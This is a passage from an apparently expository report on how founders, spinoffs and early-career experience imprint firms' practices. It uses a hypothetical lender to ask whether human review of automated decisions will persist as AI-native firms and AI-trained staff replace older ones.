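Grief could also explain the losses, but Choi and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because losses were larger when the person who died had earned more before joining, and because grief should fade within ten years. The first reason is weaker, since a well-paid colleague may also have been the one everybody relied on.

Knowledge that is lost when an employee dies, however, has not become part of the firm. If an early joiner's way of working had passed fully into routines that anyone could follow, her death should have done the firm little lasting harm once it hired a replacement. The lasting losses therefore suggest that early staff matter as individuals, as founders do, and they count slightly against the claim that structures outlast the people who built them. They count only slightly because the data measure what a firm lost when she died, but not how much of her work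 survived.

Choi and colleagues suggest that early joiners' routines become more integrated into the firm over time, which would explain why losing one harms older firms more. Another explanation is that the early joiners who stay longest tend to be those with higher earlier pay. But the researchers point out that this is also true of founders, whose deaths harm young and older firms about equally, so it cannot fully explain the difference. The American result for founders also differs from the 2015 Norwegian one, where the damage was weaker once a firm was more than seven years old. The American sample is far larger, but its "founders" include well-paid employees who may not have founded the firm.

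The effect was no stronger in high-tech industries than elsewhere. It was about twice as large for early joiners in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where a firm may depend on a few customers who know particular employees.

### Do firms change more when founders go?

In *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, Kim and Kim (2024) again used premature deaths to study how losing a founder affects change in American start-ups. Start-ups were less likely to change after a founder died, especially if the death came during a recession. This is the opposite of what we would expect if founders kept old structures in place by defending them. The effect of losing a founder was weaker when the founder had more experience in the same industry, which suggests that some founders do reinforce the status quo.

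Their explanation is that change takes coordination, which founders are unusually able to provide. In *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, Murray quotes Minjae Kim as saying that departing founders "take certain capabilities with them". At Alder, a founder who wanted to replace the second signature with software could probably persuade her oldest loan officers to accept it, but a successor who wanted the same change might fail.

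Of the studies that use deaths, this one gives the most direct support to the claim that structures outlast founders. But its finding concerns inertia in general, not specifically practices that date from the founding. Large administrative data sets are also unlikely to record whether two people sign a loan.

The result seems to conflict with SPEC, where firms still led by a founder were much more likely to have kept their blueprint than firms led by an outsider. The two findings can be reconciled because a board that hires an outsider often wants change, so many firms that replace their founders were about to change anyway. A death removes the founder without any such plan. SPEC also measured beliefs about employment, which may not change when other aspects of a firm do.

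The same distinction helps answer whether replacing a founder hurts performance. Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession?*, described earlier research as inconclusive and expected the effect to depend on factors such as the founder's ideological zeal and managerial role. Ewens and Marx, in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied venture-backed start-ups. Those that replaced their founders did worse in a simple comparison, but investors may replace founders mostly at firms already in trouble. The researchers therefore used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from joining competitors. These changes altered the supply of outside executives for reasons unrelated to any one start-up's health. Using only the replacements linked to these shifts in supply, they found that replacing the founder improved performance.

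This is compatible with the studies of deaths, because investors choose which founders to replace and usually have a successor in mind, while good and bad founders alike die without warning. The method also has a weakness, since a law that makes it easier to hire an outside chief executive probably also makes it easier to hire and lose engineers. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* reports more cautious advice from J. Daniel Kim, who says investors should not assume that firing a founder will help a company, because founders may be their best allies in making large changes.

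People who want change can still invoke a founder after the founder has died. *Enrolling Deceased Founders in Times of Change or Discontinuity* (2025) notes that several studies have considered how people invoke founders to promote change, though it calls most of this research one-sided. Alder's new chief executive could use the founder's authority to dismantle what the founder built, by telling the loan officers that she only ever wanted to avoid bad loans and that software now does this better than a second signature.

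Many legacy firms lost their founders long ago. If Kim and Kim's result holds for older firms, these legacy firms may find it harder to hand decisions to software than young firms still run by their founders. A founder who still runs an AI-native firm may also be the person best placed to add human review when a customer or insurer demands it, so the firm could change more easily in its first years than the imprinting account assumes.

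## Spinoff genealogies: what new firms take from their parents

A spinoff is a new firm founded by former employees of an existing one, called its parent. The Zeiss staff who left Jena in 1945 rebuilt parts of the old organization in West Germany, and a loan officer who leaves Alder Credit to open her own lender might take its two-signature rule with her. If spinoffs copy their parents, a lender founded in 2026 may work partly the way lenders did in 1994.

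### Tracing founders to their old employers

To test for inheritance, researchers find out where a new firm's founders used to work and measure the same feature in the new firm and its parent. Then they check whether the new firm resembles its parent more than it resembles other comparable firms.

How much spinoffs seem to inherit depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose that 70 of 100 lenders founded by people from two-signature firms also require two signatures, but so do 60 of 100 other lenders founded in the same towns and years. Inheritance from a parent is then needed to explain only about ten of the 70.

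Law firms suit genealogical research because an annual American directory lists each firm's lawyers and their ranks, so a researcher can follow a lawyer from one firm to the next. In *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, Phillips (2002) used the directory to trace the origins of 513 law partnerships in Silicon Valley between 1946 and 1996. The valley had six partnerships in 1946 and 209 in 1996. Phillips classified 137 of the 513 firms (27%) as spinoffs, meaning that at least one founder had worked at another local law firm in the previous three years.

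Some of the other firms were branches of firms based in other cities, and others probably had founders who had practised elsewhere. The study therefore compares firms that have a local parent with firms that don't, and some of the second group may have had a parent in another city, such as Los Angeles.

### How the parents and spinoffs fared

Phillips found that in their first six years, spinoffs had a hazard of failure about 38% lower than that of firms whose founders had no local experience. If the firms without local experience closed at 8% a year, 61 of every 100 would be left after six years, compared with 74 spinoffs. After the sixth year, there was no clear difference in hazard.

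The table compares spinoffs with one another, using the same calculation as the table for SPEC's failures. Only the first and third figures clearly differ from no effect.

| Type of spinoff | Compared with | Hazard of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's name was in the parent's title | Founder was an associate | 0.4 times |
| Founder was another partner | Founder was an associate | 0.5 times |
| Parent had recently failed | Parent had not | 2.3 times |
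| More than one parent | One parent | 2.4 times |

Partners own a law firm, while associates are salaried lawyers who usually have to leave if they don't become partners. A departing partner can take clients, contacts and junior colleagues to a new firm. These resources are useful to the new firm, but they aren't an imprint, since a lawyer could bring her old clients to a firm that worked in a completely different way.

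Phillips could not separate these resources from routines, partly because reliable data on clients did not exist. The last two rows of the table give some reason to think routines matter too. Founders from two firms should have more contacts than founders from one, so they should do better if only contacts mattered. They seem to have done worse, perhaps because they had to agree on whose methods to use. But only 19 spinoffs had more than one parent. Founders from failed firms may have brought bad routines, or they may have been worse lawyers.

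In the year that someone left to found a spinoff, the parent firm's hazard of failure rose to about four times its usual level. It then fell slowly, and the coefficients imply that it was still double after seven years. The increase was largest when a name partner left. It was also larger when the two firms competed more closely. The parent's hazard rose by about half when the spinoff worked in no more than a quarter of the parent's areas of law, but to around seven times the usual level when it worked in more than half of them. Small firms that lost an associate to a spinoff, however, became less likely to fail, possibly because the two firms could send each other work.

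Part of the apparent harm to parent firms could come from how failure was defined. A firm counted as failed once it had only one lawyer left, so a lawyer who left a two-lawyer firm to found a new one automatically caused the parent to be counted as failed. The models allow very small firms to have a higher failure rate and account for departures at each rank, which should remove much, but perhaps not all, of this problem.

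The parents may also have been in trouble before the spinoffs. To test this, Phillips estimated each firm's risk of failure from its size, age, growth and other characteristics, and found that riskier firms were not clearly more likely to produce spinoffs. This weakens that explanation, but directories don't record quarrels between partners. A quarrel could make one partner leave and also bring down the firm, even if the new competitor did no harm.

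The result bears on how quickly AI-native firms could replace legacy firms. A new lender founded by Alder's best officers competes with Alder and also takes away the people Alder would need in order to respond. However, losing three employees would hardly affect a bank with 50,000. No law firm in the data had more than 500 lawyers, and Phillips cautions that the harm to parents may be limited to small and medium-sized organizations.

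### Inheriting a hierarchy

Survival figures don't show whether a spinoff works like its parent. Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, addressed part of this question by asking whether spinoffs inherit their parents' treatment of women. None of the firms had a woman associate before 1963, so the study covers the 421 firms founded after 1962. Of these, 134 were spinoffs, and only 18 of those had a woman partner by 1996.

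The study measured the share of a parent firm's history in which it had at least one woman partner, up to the founder's departure, and did the same for women associates. It also counted the years each founder had worked there alongside women of either rank. These measures can differ. Suppose a firm opens in 1970 and has a woman partner only from 1975 to 1980. A man joins in 1985 and leaves in 1990 to start his own firm. The parent had a woman partner for a quarter of its history, but the founder never worked with her. If her presence still affects his firm, it must be through something that remained after she left, such as rules on working hours or on how partners assign cases.

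A parent firm's history predicted how quickly its spinoffs appointed their first woman partner. When a parent had had a woman partner for ten percentage points more of its history, its spinoffs did so at about 2.4 times the rate. When it had had women associates for ten points more of its history, but a woman partner for the same share, the rate was about half as high. Whether the founders had personally worked with women partners made no clear difference overall, though it did seem to matter among all-male founding teams.

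Women's chances of promotion were no different at firms whose parents had never employed a woman lawyer than at firms without a local parent. They were worst at spinoffs of firms that had long employed women as associates without promoting them. A general difference between progressive and old-fashioned firms does not easily explain why these spinoffs were worse for women than spinoffs of firms with no women lawyers, but we would expect this result if founders copied a particular hierarchy.

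The sizes of these effects are not believable. Extrapolated from a parent that never had a woman partner to one that always did, the first estimate implies a more than 7,000-fold increase in the rate. The model estimates 30 coefficients from 18 events, which is even fewer events per coefficient than in SPEC, where 21 effects were estimated from 28 failures. Adding the firms without local parents brings in more events, but the comparison between kinds of spinoff still depends on the same 18. The direction of the effects stayed the same across several versions of the model, so it deserves more trust than their size.

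Phillips also says that he did not identify specific routines passing from one firm to another. He instead lists policies that founders might plausibly copy, such as generous maternity leave. A firm that offers it may attract many women associates and then refuse to promote those who take it. A founder who copies both the leave and how partners judge those who take it may believe that her new firm is progressive, while reproducing a hierarchy in which women stay junior.

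There is some indirect evidence that routines were involved. Spinoffs whose associate-to-partner ratio differed more from the parent's were less affected by the parent's history of women partners. We would expect this if founders copied a package of practices, and those who changed one part also changed others. The corresponding result for women associates was too uncertain to support or contradict this explanation.

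### Know-how and culture

Research on manufacturing has mostly examined the knowledge that spinoffs inherit. Rajshree Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2004 that disk-drive spinoffs tended to start with better technical and market knowledge, and to survive longer, when their parents had more of it. Steven Klepper found a similar pattern in cars and lasers. Some of the most successful later car makers were spinoffs of the leading early ones, and laser spinoffs often began with a type of laser that their parent already made.

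Founders can take this kind of knowledge with them without also taking the parent's way of organizing. An engineer who knows how to build a disk drive can do so in a firm with strict approval procedures or one with none. These industries therefore offer good evidence that founders take valuable things from their old firms, but much weaker evidence that they take a way of making decisions.

Ahn and Greve (2025), in *Cultural Spawning*, studied the transfer of culture more directly, in American technology start-ups. They drew the start-ups from Crunchbase, a database of young companies, and used software to identify elements of each company's culture in reviews that employees had posted on Glassdoor. They found that start-ups took on elements of the culture of the firm their founder had left. The transfer was stronger when the founder had spent longer at the parent, and when the parent's culture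 was more coherent or more unusual.

Suppose 20% of employee reviews at a typical technology firm mention caution, compared with 40% at a parent firm and 28% at its spinoff. The spinoff is closer to the typical firm than to its parent, but it still exceeds the typical firm by 8 points, or 40% of the 20-point gap between that firm and the parent. If only 22% of the parent's reviews mentioned caution, even a perfect copy would differ from the typical firm by just two points, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. Spinoffs could therefore appear to take more from unusual parents partly because the resemblance is easier to detect.

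Employee reviews have the advantage that the people who work under a founder's model describe the result, whereas in SPEC the founder described the model himself. But a start-up has no reviews until it has employees, and unhappy employees may be especially keen to write them. Reviews also describe what work feels like, so an employee might write that managers are careful and fair without mentioning whether anyone can stop an automated decision.

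Many start-ups have founders from several firms. In *Agreeing to Be Different*, Ahn proposes that founding teams with very different cultural backgrounds settle their disagreements by adopting whatever culture people already take for granted. This tendency should be stronger when the founders have similar power. If a banker who wants two signatures on a loan starts a lender with an engineer who wants none, they may end up doing what most lenders do. That would have meant human review in 1994, but it may not once automated lending is common.

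### Founders who chose their parent, and founders who rejected it

A spinoff can resemble its parent without having inherited anything from it. A cautious person may join Alder because it is cautious and later found a cautious lender, as she would have done without ever working there. Founders also bring traits that predate their time at the parent firm. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues found that a firm's initial culture reflected its founders' cultural heritage, the racial diversity of their birthplace and the business environment at the time.

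To account for lawyers choosing firms that suited them, Phillips recorded the share of women at each rank of the parent firm in the year each future founder joined. Founders who had joined firms with more women partners were more likely to appoint one later, so lawyers' choice of firm probably explains some of the resemblance between parent and new firm. The parent's longer history still mattered after he accounted for these shares.

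This control is reasonable but incomplete. A young lawyer might choose a firm because its partners seem open-minded, years before they promote a woman. The share of women partners would be zero when he joined, so the control would miss his reason for joining. To rule this out, a researcher would need a setting where future founders ended up at firms nearly by chance, such as through which firms happened to be hiring the year they left law school.

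Some founders leave because they dislike how the parent firm works. Craig Johnson, a partner at Wilson Sonsini, the leading law firm in Silicon Valley, helped found the Venture Law Group partly to get away from his old firm's organization of work, path to partnership and rules for sharing profits. Clients reportedly noticed no change in how the lawyers dealt with them, which suggests that the new firm kept its parent's approach to clients.

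Feldman and Ozcan found a similar pattern in Denmark, where new organizations had more varied practices than established ones. Founders who had disagreed with their former employer about strategy set up organizations whose strategic orientation differed more from the employer's. So spinoffs can add variety as well as copy what exists.

A researcher who looks only at averages can miss inheritance when some founders reject their parents' practices. Suppose 1,000 loan officers work at lenders that require a second signature, and 700 like the rule while 300 dislike it. If 2% of those who like it and 10% of those who dislike it leave to start lenders, the founders will include 14 supporters and 30 opponents, so opponents will make up 68% of the founders, compared with 30% of the officers. If each founder acts on his or her opinion, most of the new lenders will not require a second signature, even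 though working under the rule may have helped form all of those opinions. Among the law firms, opposite effects canceled out. On average, spinoffs appointed women partners at the same rate as other firms, and differences appeared only when Phillips grouped the spinoffs by their parents' history.

He expected former associates to copy their old firm more than former partners would, since associates have usually seen only one way of running a firm, while partners often leave because they want a different one. As he expected, the parent's history affected firms founded by former associates more, roughly three times as strongly as those founded by former partners.

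In the 2002 study, however, firms founded by name partners were the most like their parents, both in their areas of law and in their ratio of associates to partners. The 2005 paper suggests that former partners copy routines for dealing with clients, while former associates copy the organization of work. This explains the similarity in areas of law but not in the ratio, which that paper uses to measure how a firm organizes work. Together, the studies support the idea that rank affects what founders copy, but it remains uncertain who copies the internal organization most faithfully.

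### Founders of AI-native firms

None of these studies measured whether spinoffs inherit their parents' rules for reviewing and approving decisions. It is therefore unknown whether founders from older firms bring human control into AI-native firms, and the law firms are only an analogy.

Career data could at least show where such founders come from, which Bena, Bian and Giannetti examine for AI-native start-ups. In *Founder Factories*, Derrien, Gonzales-Hishinuma and Landier matched career histories from around the world to the outcomes of the start-ups those people founded, and scored each employer by how often its former employees built unusually large start-ups. The same kind of data could separate founders who had worked at banks from those who had worked at software companies. But an employer's name doesn't show whether a founder approved loans there or thought that work was worthwhile.

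If the analogy holds, a founder's reason for leaving will matter as much as which employer they left. A junior loan officer who has only ever seen two people sign a loan may set up her own firm that way without thinking about it, but a head of credit who spent five years trying to abolish the second signature probably won't. People who start lenders built around AI seem more likely than other founders to have left out of frustration with such controls, so their former employers may be a poor guide to how they treat human review.

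The technology may also leave founders less to copy from their parent firms. Phillips expected inheritance to be weaker where technical requirements determine most of a firm's routines, and where the new firm is a different kind of organization from its parent. A law firm that splits off from another does much the same work with the same kinds of people, but a lender with four employees and software that decides 10,000 applications a day could not reproduce Alder's review system, even if all four had trained there.

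A spinoff could copy the appearance of its parent's oversight system. The founders might keep a screen on which an officer approves each loan, along with their old colleagues' habit of approving loans without reading the files. As with maternity leave at the law firms, the new firm would inherit both the written policy and the practice that undermined it. A study of inherited oversight would therefore need to record how often reviewers in both firms change or stop a decision.

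Inheritance could also work against human control in later generations. Many of the first founders of AI-native firms have presumably worked in places where people reviewed important decisions. Some of their employees will start their own firms. An employee whose only job has been at a lender with no human review is much like the associates who knew only one law firm, and may leave review out without ever deciding against it.

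## Career studies: what managers carry from early jobs

Most people who leave a firm take a job at an existing one rather than found their own, and a few end up running it. If they bring habits with them, an old firm's way of working depends partly on where its current managers trained. It could then change as those managers retire, even if the formal rules stay the same.

### What an early job can leave behind

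Monica Higgins, then a professor at Harvard Business School, published a book on career imprints in 2005. In *Career Imprinting*, a Bridgespan interview about the book, she divides an imprint into capabilities, connections, confidence in particular ways of learning, and cognition, which includes assumptions about the best way to work. A loan officer who trained at Alder Credit might leave with the ability to read a balance sheet, the phone numbers of forty local accountants, and a belief that nobody should approve a loan alone. Only the belief is a norm about human control, and the officer could lose it while keeping the rest.

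Higgins also distinguishes an imprint, which belongs to a particular time and place, from a firm's culture, which often stays much the same for a long time if it is healthy. People who trained at Alder in 1995 and in 2025 worked under the same two-signature rule, but the 1995 group learned to read files, while the 2025 group may have learned to click through a queue.

Higgins's book studies the careers of top managers of biotechnology companies. According to the table of contents on the bookseller Hugendubel's website, it follows a first wave of managers, the "Baxter Boys", from the health care company Baxter into biotechnology. Higgins compares Baxter's imprint with those of Merck, Johnson & Johnson and Abbott, which helps rule out the possibility that any large health care company would have left the same mark, but not that Baxter hired unusually enterprising people in the first place.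 Contacts could also explain some of what such managers achieve. Kim and Higgins used 3,200 career histories of managers who took biotechnology firms public between 1979 and 1996 to study how such firms formed alliances with established organizations.

### Chief executives who started in a recession

Schoar and Zuo (2011), in *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, studied beliefs about risk using people's year of birth, which they can't choose the way they choose a first employer. They took chief executives of large listed American companies who were in office at some point between 1992 and 2010, and checked whether the country had been in recession in the year each turned 24, the most common age for starting a first job. They didn't use the actual starting year because well-informed graduates might wait for a recession to end.

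About a fifth of the executives counted as recession starters. Among the 2,058 executives with nearly complete career histories, recession starters reached the top job about a year and a half sooner than the others, but at firms about 20% smaller. The first listed company they worked for also had sales about 25% lower than other executives' first listed company.

To measure management style, Schoar and Zuo used a larger group of 4,152 chief executives and compared each firm with itself under different leaders. Under a chief executive who started work in a recession, a firm with $1 billion in assets would spend about $4 million less a year on buildings and equipment and another $4 million less on research and development. It would also have slightly less debt, and its sales would grow 1.6 percentage points more slowly, but its return on assets would be about the same.

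These differences are small, but they appear some twenty years after the first job. They don't show what would happen if firms were randomly assigned managers who started work in a recession, since a board that wants to cut costs may look for a cautious leader. Schoar and Zuo found no significant shift in firms' policies in the year before the appointment, which suggests that the change wouldn't have happened without the new manager. Recession starters and other managers also had similar degrees from similar universities, though they could have differed in ways that a biography doesn't record.

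The results may also be statistically weak because the study covers thousands of executives but only a handful of recessions. Everyone born in 1951, for example, turned 24 in 1975 and so has the same label. Schoar and Zuo checked their results by assigning recession labels at random 1,000 times, and only seven of these trials gave a result for capital spending as strong as the real one. But they seem to have drawn a label for each executive separately, while real recessions affect whole birth years together. If people born in 1951 were cautious for some other reason, this check wouldn't reveal it. However, only 21% of the executives started work at 24, so many with the recession label probably began in better years, which would make the estimated effects too small.

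Part of the effect came through the kinds of first jobs available in a recession. When Schoar and Zuo accounted for the size of the first employer and whether it was private, the gap in the size of the firms that executives later ran shrank by almost half. By analogy, the year a manager started work may be a poor measure of whether she trained "before AI". Someone who in 2019 joined a lender where software already made every decision might have less experience of human review than someone who joins a small bank with paper files in 2026.

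### When an early habit helps

Caution is more useful to a manager in some years than in others. In *Imprint-environment Fit and Performance*, Tilcsik (2014) followed professionals at two information technology services firms over time and drew on interviews. Earlier research had suggested that people who join in good times may do better in the long run because they get more chances to build skills and a reputation. According to the University of Toronto's summary, *Best job performance comes from match between first and later work experiences* (2015), performance depended on how closely the conditions at the start matched those in which the person later worked.

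The argument is that a firm's fortunes when someone joins affect the work that person sees. In a rich year, a new consultant might learn to offer clients extra features, and in a poor year she might learn to finish with whatever is at hand. She keeps working that way after the firm's fortunes change, so her performance depends on how much current conditions differ from those she learned in.

A simple invented formula shows what this implies. Let resources run from 0 to 10, and let

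*rating = 100 − 4 × |resources now − resources when hired|*

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts. In the five years after hiring, resources are 4, 5, 6, 5 and 2.

| Resources when hired | Average rating over five years | Rating in the last, lean year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 82 | 72 |
| 5 | 96 | 88 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 |

The person hired at 5 does best on average because most years are ordinary. The Rotman School of Management gives the same reason why people who join at either extreme may be at a disadvantage unless that extreme returns. In the lean year, the person hired at 2 does better than everyone else, so the same habit can make her look mediocre for four years and excellent in the fifth.

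This pattern is also evidence against a simple form of self-selection. If booming firms just hired better people, those people should do better in every later year, whereas under the fit account the ranking should change with conditions. Selection could still produce the pattern if thrifty people are more willing to join struggling firms, since they would do well in later lean years even if they had learned nothing there.

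Schoar and Zuo's results don't fit neatly with this. They tested whether recession starters performed better during recessions and found no evidence that they did. They take this as support for the idea that styles stay fixed once formed, but a fixed style should suit some conditions better than others, and they didn't find that. Spending less may not be what gets a large company through a recession, or boards may already match leaders to firms well enough to hide the effect.

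### Learning from a particular person

Recessions and company fortunes affect everyone who joins at the same time. A norm such as "read the file before you sign" more plausibly passes from one person to another. Self-selection is a greater danger with such norms because people often choose whom they learn from.

Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, studied this problem using data on the training and later work of academic biomedical scientists. They found that young scientists tended to adopt their advisers' attitude to commercial science, as measured by whether they patented their work. Their argument against self-selection starts with how advisers and young scientists pair up, which they call "partially deliberate" matching. Each side chooses the other for the few things that matter most to the work, such as the research topic, and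 is then exposed to opinions it did not consider when choosing.

Research topic could still bias the comparison, since some topics produce more patents. One of their methods, inverse probability weighting, adjusts for such differences. In an invented example, 100 young scientists work on drugs and 100 on basic biology. Half of the drug group and a tenth of the biology group will later patent, whoever trains them. If 80 of the drug group and 20 of the biology group have advisers who patent, then 42% of those with such advisers will later patent, compared with 18% of the others, even though the advisers have no influence.

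Weighting gives more weight to people who were less likely to get the kind of adviser they had. A biologist with a patenting adviser had a 20% chance of getting one, so she counts five times, while a drug researcher with one had an 80% chance and counts 1.25 times. After weighting, the group with patenting advisers and the group without each represent 100 drug researchers and 100 biologists, and the rate is 30% in both. Liu and colleagues still found that advisers had an influence after weighting their real data.

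Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects which adviser a scientist gets and affects her later patenting only through that adviser. An ideal instrument would be a place that happened to open in one laboratory and not in another in the month she applied. The researchers also added qualitative evidence. The three methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the adviser's influence the more likely explanation.

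In an experiment described in Eesley and Wang's *Social Influence in Career Choice*, students in an entrepreneurship class were randomly assigned either an entrepreneur or someone else as a mentor, so their existing career interests didn't determine which kind they got. Those with an entrepreneur were more likely to go into entrepreneurial careers, and the effect was strongest among students whose parents weren't entrepreneurs. A mentor may matter most to people who haven't already learned another way of working at home. But the experiment measured which careers students entered, so it doesn't show whether they went on to work the way their mentors did.

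### Do people learn to check in the same way?

These studies measured spending, job performance, patents and careers. None measured whether a manager reviewed or stopped a decision, so any conclusion about human control is an inference. Auditors would make a closer comparison because their job is to check. Schoar and Zuo mention a 2016 study by He and colleagues that takes a similar approach to auditors, but even there, a bad economy at the start of a career is different from close supervision.

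A direct test would compare people who trained under different rules and later worked under the same one. Suppose a bank stops requiring second signatures in 2010. Some officers it hired in 2009 and 2011 later move to the same lender, which lets them decide how much to check. A researcher could place a few loans with known errors in each officer's queue. If the 2009 group opened more files and found more of the errors, the early rule probably left a habit. The same design would work for doctors, pilots or engineers whose supervision changed on a known date. To study AI, an employer could randomly assign some trainees to work without it for their first six months and give everyone the same test two years later.

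Such a test should score the habit and the skill separately, because human control needs both authority and ability. Alder can teach a recruit in an afternoon that she must check the software, but learning to recognise a bad loan takes longer. If one loan in a thousand is bad and she reads 20 a day for 250 days, she sees about five bad loans a year. If software decides and she reads only a 5% sample of the same loans, she sees about one every four years. She might check every file in her sample carefully and still have little idea what to look for.

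Older officers have a different gap, because they learned to check applicants and colleagues, whose mistakes may not resemble those of software. A recruit who has used AI since school may have seen it fail hundreds of times and trust it less than her supervisor does. So learning the job before AI doesn't guarantee better oversight of it, although it probably gives people more practice at deciding unaided.

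The fit result suggests that the norm could also disappear well before the people who hold it retire. An officer who reads every file will look slow next to colleagues who accept the software's answer, and in years when the software works well, she may get poor ratings and miss promotions. If the software starts to fail in the sixth year, Alder will need her, but she may have left in the fourth. This extrapolates from consultants at two firms, so it's more a risk to look for than a prediction.

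### When the people trained before AI retire

If managers carry the norm of human review, it should weaken as they leave. Schoar and Zuo describe a similar pattern in Graham and Narasimhan's research on company presidents who were in charge during the Great Depression. Their companies' debt fell after the crisis, then rose again in the 1940s at companies whose Depression-era president had retired or left. These presidents were already running companies when the shock came, so this wasn't an early-career imprint, and the war also changed a great deal in the 1940s. Still, the pattern suggests that some of the companies' apparent caution came from their individual presidents.

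The process would be slow at the top, because the average chief executive in Schoar and Zuo's data took about 22 years to reach the job, at around 47. Someone who starts work in 2026 and follows that path will take over around 2048. But a founder can run an AI-native firm at 25, so people without pre-AI experience may lead new firms decades before they lead old ones.

Below the top, the timing depends on rank. Suppose careers at Alder last 40 years, people become managers after 15, staff are spread evenly over those 40 years, and everyone who starts from 2026 on trains with AI. In 2041, every manager would have trained before AI, and every officer below them would have trained with it. The managers might sincerely insist on human review, even though the officers doing it might never have decided a loan themselves. After that, the share of managers trained before AI would fall by four percentage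 points a year, reaching zero in 2066.

A study that followed firms would record any loss of review at Alder as conversion, because the same firm has changed its practice. But the loss could come from cohort replacement among employees within the firm, without any individual changing their mind. This could happen even if no AI-native firm ever took a customer from Alder.

Recruits could instead learn the norm from the officers who train them, as the young scientists seem to have learned from their advisers. If 70% of each generation learned it, about 34% of the third generation would still have it (0.7³). The share who learn it probably depends on what recruits see their seniors do. A recruit who sits beside an officer approving 600 loans a day will learn to work at that pace, even if the officer remembers reading every page in 1994.

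### Fewer first jobs

This route depends on people having a first job where they can learn to check work. If software takes over the routine files that beginners used to read, firms may hire fewer beginners, and AI-native firms may hire very few from the start.

The effect on an old firm could be misleading for a long time. Suppose Alder has 100 officers spread evenly over 40-year careers, so 50 will retire in the next 20 years.

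| Hiring of beginners | Officers after 20 years | Trained before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Replace everyone who retires | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Replace half | 75 | 50 (67%) |
| Replace nobody | 50 | 50 (100%) |

The number of officers trained before AI is the same in every row, but their share is highest where Alder has stopped hiring. A survey that reported only the share would make the old norm look strongest at the firm that had stopped passing it on. Twenty years later, those officers would all be gone in all three cases, and in the third nobody would be left to replace them.

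Alder could hire experienced people, and Higgins recommends looking for candidates whose former employers are known for the skills a firm wants. That helps one firm, but if most lenders stop training beginners, they will all recruit from the same shrinking group. Alder could also train people without giving them the old job. It has thirty years of loan files and knows which borrowers defaulted, so a course built on 40 bad loans would show a trainee as many as she would see in 160 years of reading the 5% sample. She would still need to see a senior officer overrule the software now and then to learn that the firm allows it.

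## Digital-native and legacy firms compared

Factories had to adapt to the electric motor, and banks to the internet. In both cases, some firms started with the new technology, while others already had buildings, staff and customers when it arrived. Comparing the two groups offers a rough test of whether newcomers organize themselves differently and whether older firms catch up.

### Factories built around a shaft

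A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. History News Network describes the resulting factories as having many floors stacked around the engine, with drive belts all running at the same speed. Machines stood where the shaft could reach them, even if half-finished goods then had to travel up and down the building.

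An owner who bought an electric motor could put it where the steam engine had been and change nothing else. Some later used several motors, each driving a short shaft for a group of machines, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. Only then could they put the whole factory on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the move from shafts and belts to individual motors to between 1880 and 1930, and argues that the energy it saved mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same capital and labour.

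Factories were slow to switch to electric power. Edison's generating stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but according to Paul David (1990), electricity supplied only about 5% of the power driving factory machinery around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the sharp acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, when factories adopted a new way of working based on electric power.

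Owners often had a good reason to wait. Suppose an old mill costs $100,000 a year to run, while a new single-storey plant would cost $80,000 a year to run plus $30,000 a year for the building. A firm that already owns the mill would spend $110,000 a year if it moved, so it stays. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way. If an old-style mill would also cost $30,000 a year to build, the newcomer would spend $130,000 a year on the mill or $110,000 on the new plant, so it chooses the plant.

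A factory's founding date could therefore predict its layout for decades, even if nobody there shared the founder's beliefs. This kind of persistence ends when the mill wears out or the new plant becomes cheap enough to run (below $70,000 in the example).

Old computer systems may play a similar role in AI adoption, though firms can replace them more easily than a mill. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that AI use in factories was associated with cloud computing and predictive analytics, but not with older on-premises computer systems.

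### Which firms use AI

Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) provides the most recent official figures by age of firm. In April and early May 2026, 9,251 businesses reported whether they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months. The table's last column is calculated from the share of AI users in each age group that reported using AI for decision-making systems.

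| Age of business | Used AI | Used an AI decision-making system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years or less | 21.7% | 2.2% |
| 3 to 10 years | 25.0% | 3.8% |
| 11 to 20 years | 18.4% | 2.9% |
| More than 20 years | 15.0% | 1.7% |

Businesses that started between about 2016 and 2023 used AI most, followed by the newest businesses, and those more than 20 years old used it least. Most of the leading group probably opened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which makes those firms legacy firms with respect to today's AI. The gap between the leading group and the newest businesses is small enough that it could be chance, particularly as few of the businesses surveyed can have been both very new and users of AI.

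Decision-making systems bear most directly on human control, but they are still rare. Among Canadian businesses of all ages, the share using them rose from about 0.7% in 2025 to 2.6% in 2026. Such a system might approve loans by itself or only advise the person who does, and the figures don't separate the two.

The share of Canadian businesses using AI rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2026. Electricity's share of factory power took about nine years to rise over the same range, assuming it followed a standard S-shaped curve from 5% in 1900 to 50% in 1920. But this comparison overstates how much faster AI spread. A business counts as a user if it used AI for anything in producing its goods or services, while a factory that ran one machine in a hundred on electricity added very little to electricity's share of power.

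American surveys also find that younger firms use AI more, but size matters more than age. *A.I. Adoption in America* (McElheran, 2024) uses Census Bureau survey responses from 447,000 firms to estimate that 5.8% of American firms used AI in 2017. Among firms in the same state and industry, the oldest were one or two percentage points less likely to use it than younger firms. The largest 1% of firms in an industry were nearly nine points more likely to use it than firms of below-median size. Use has grown since then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026.

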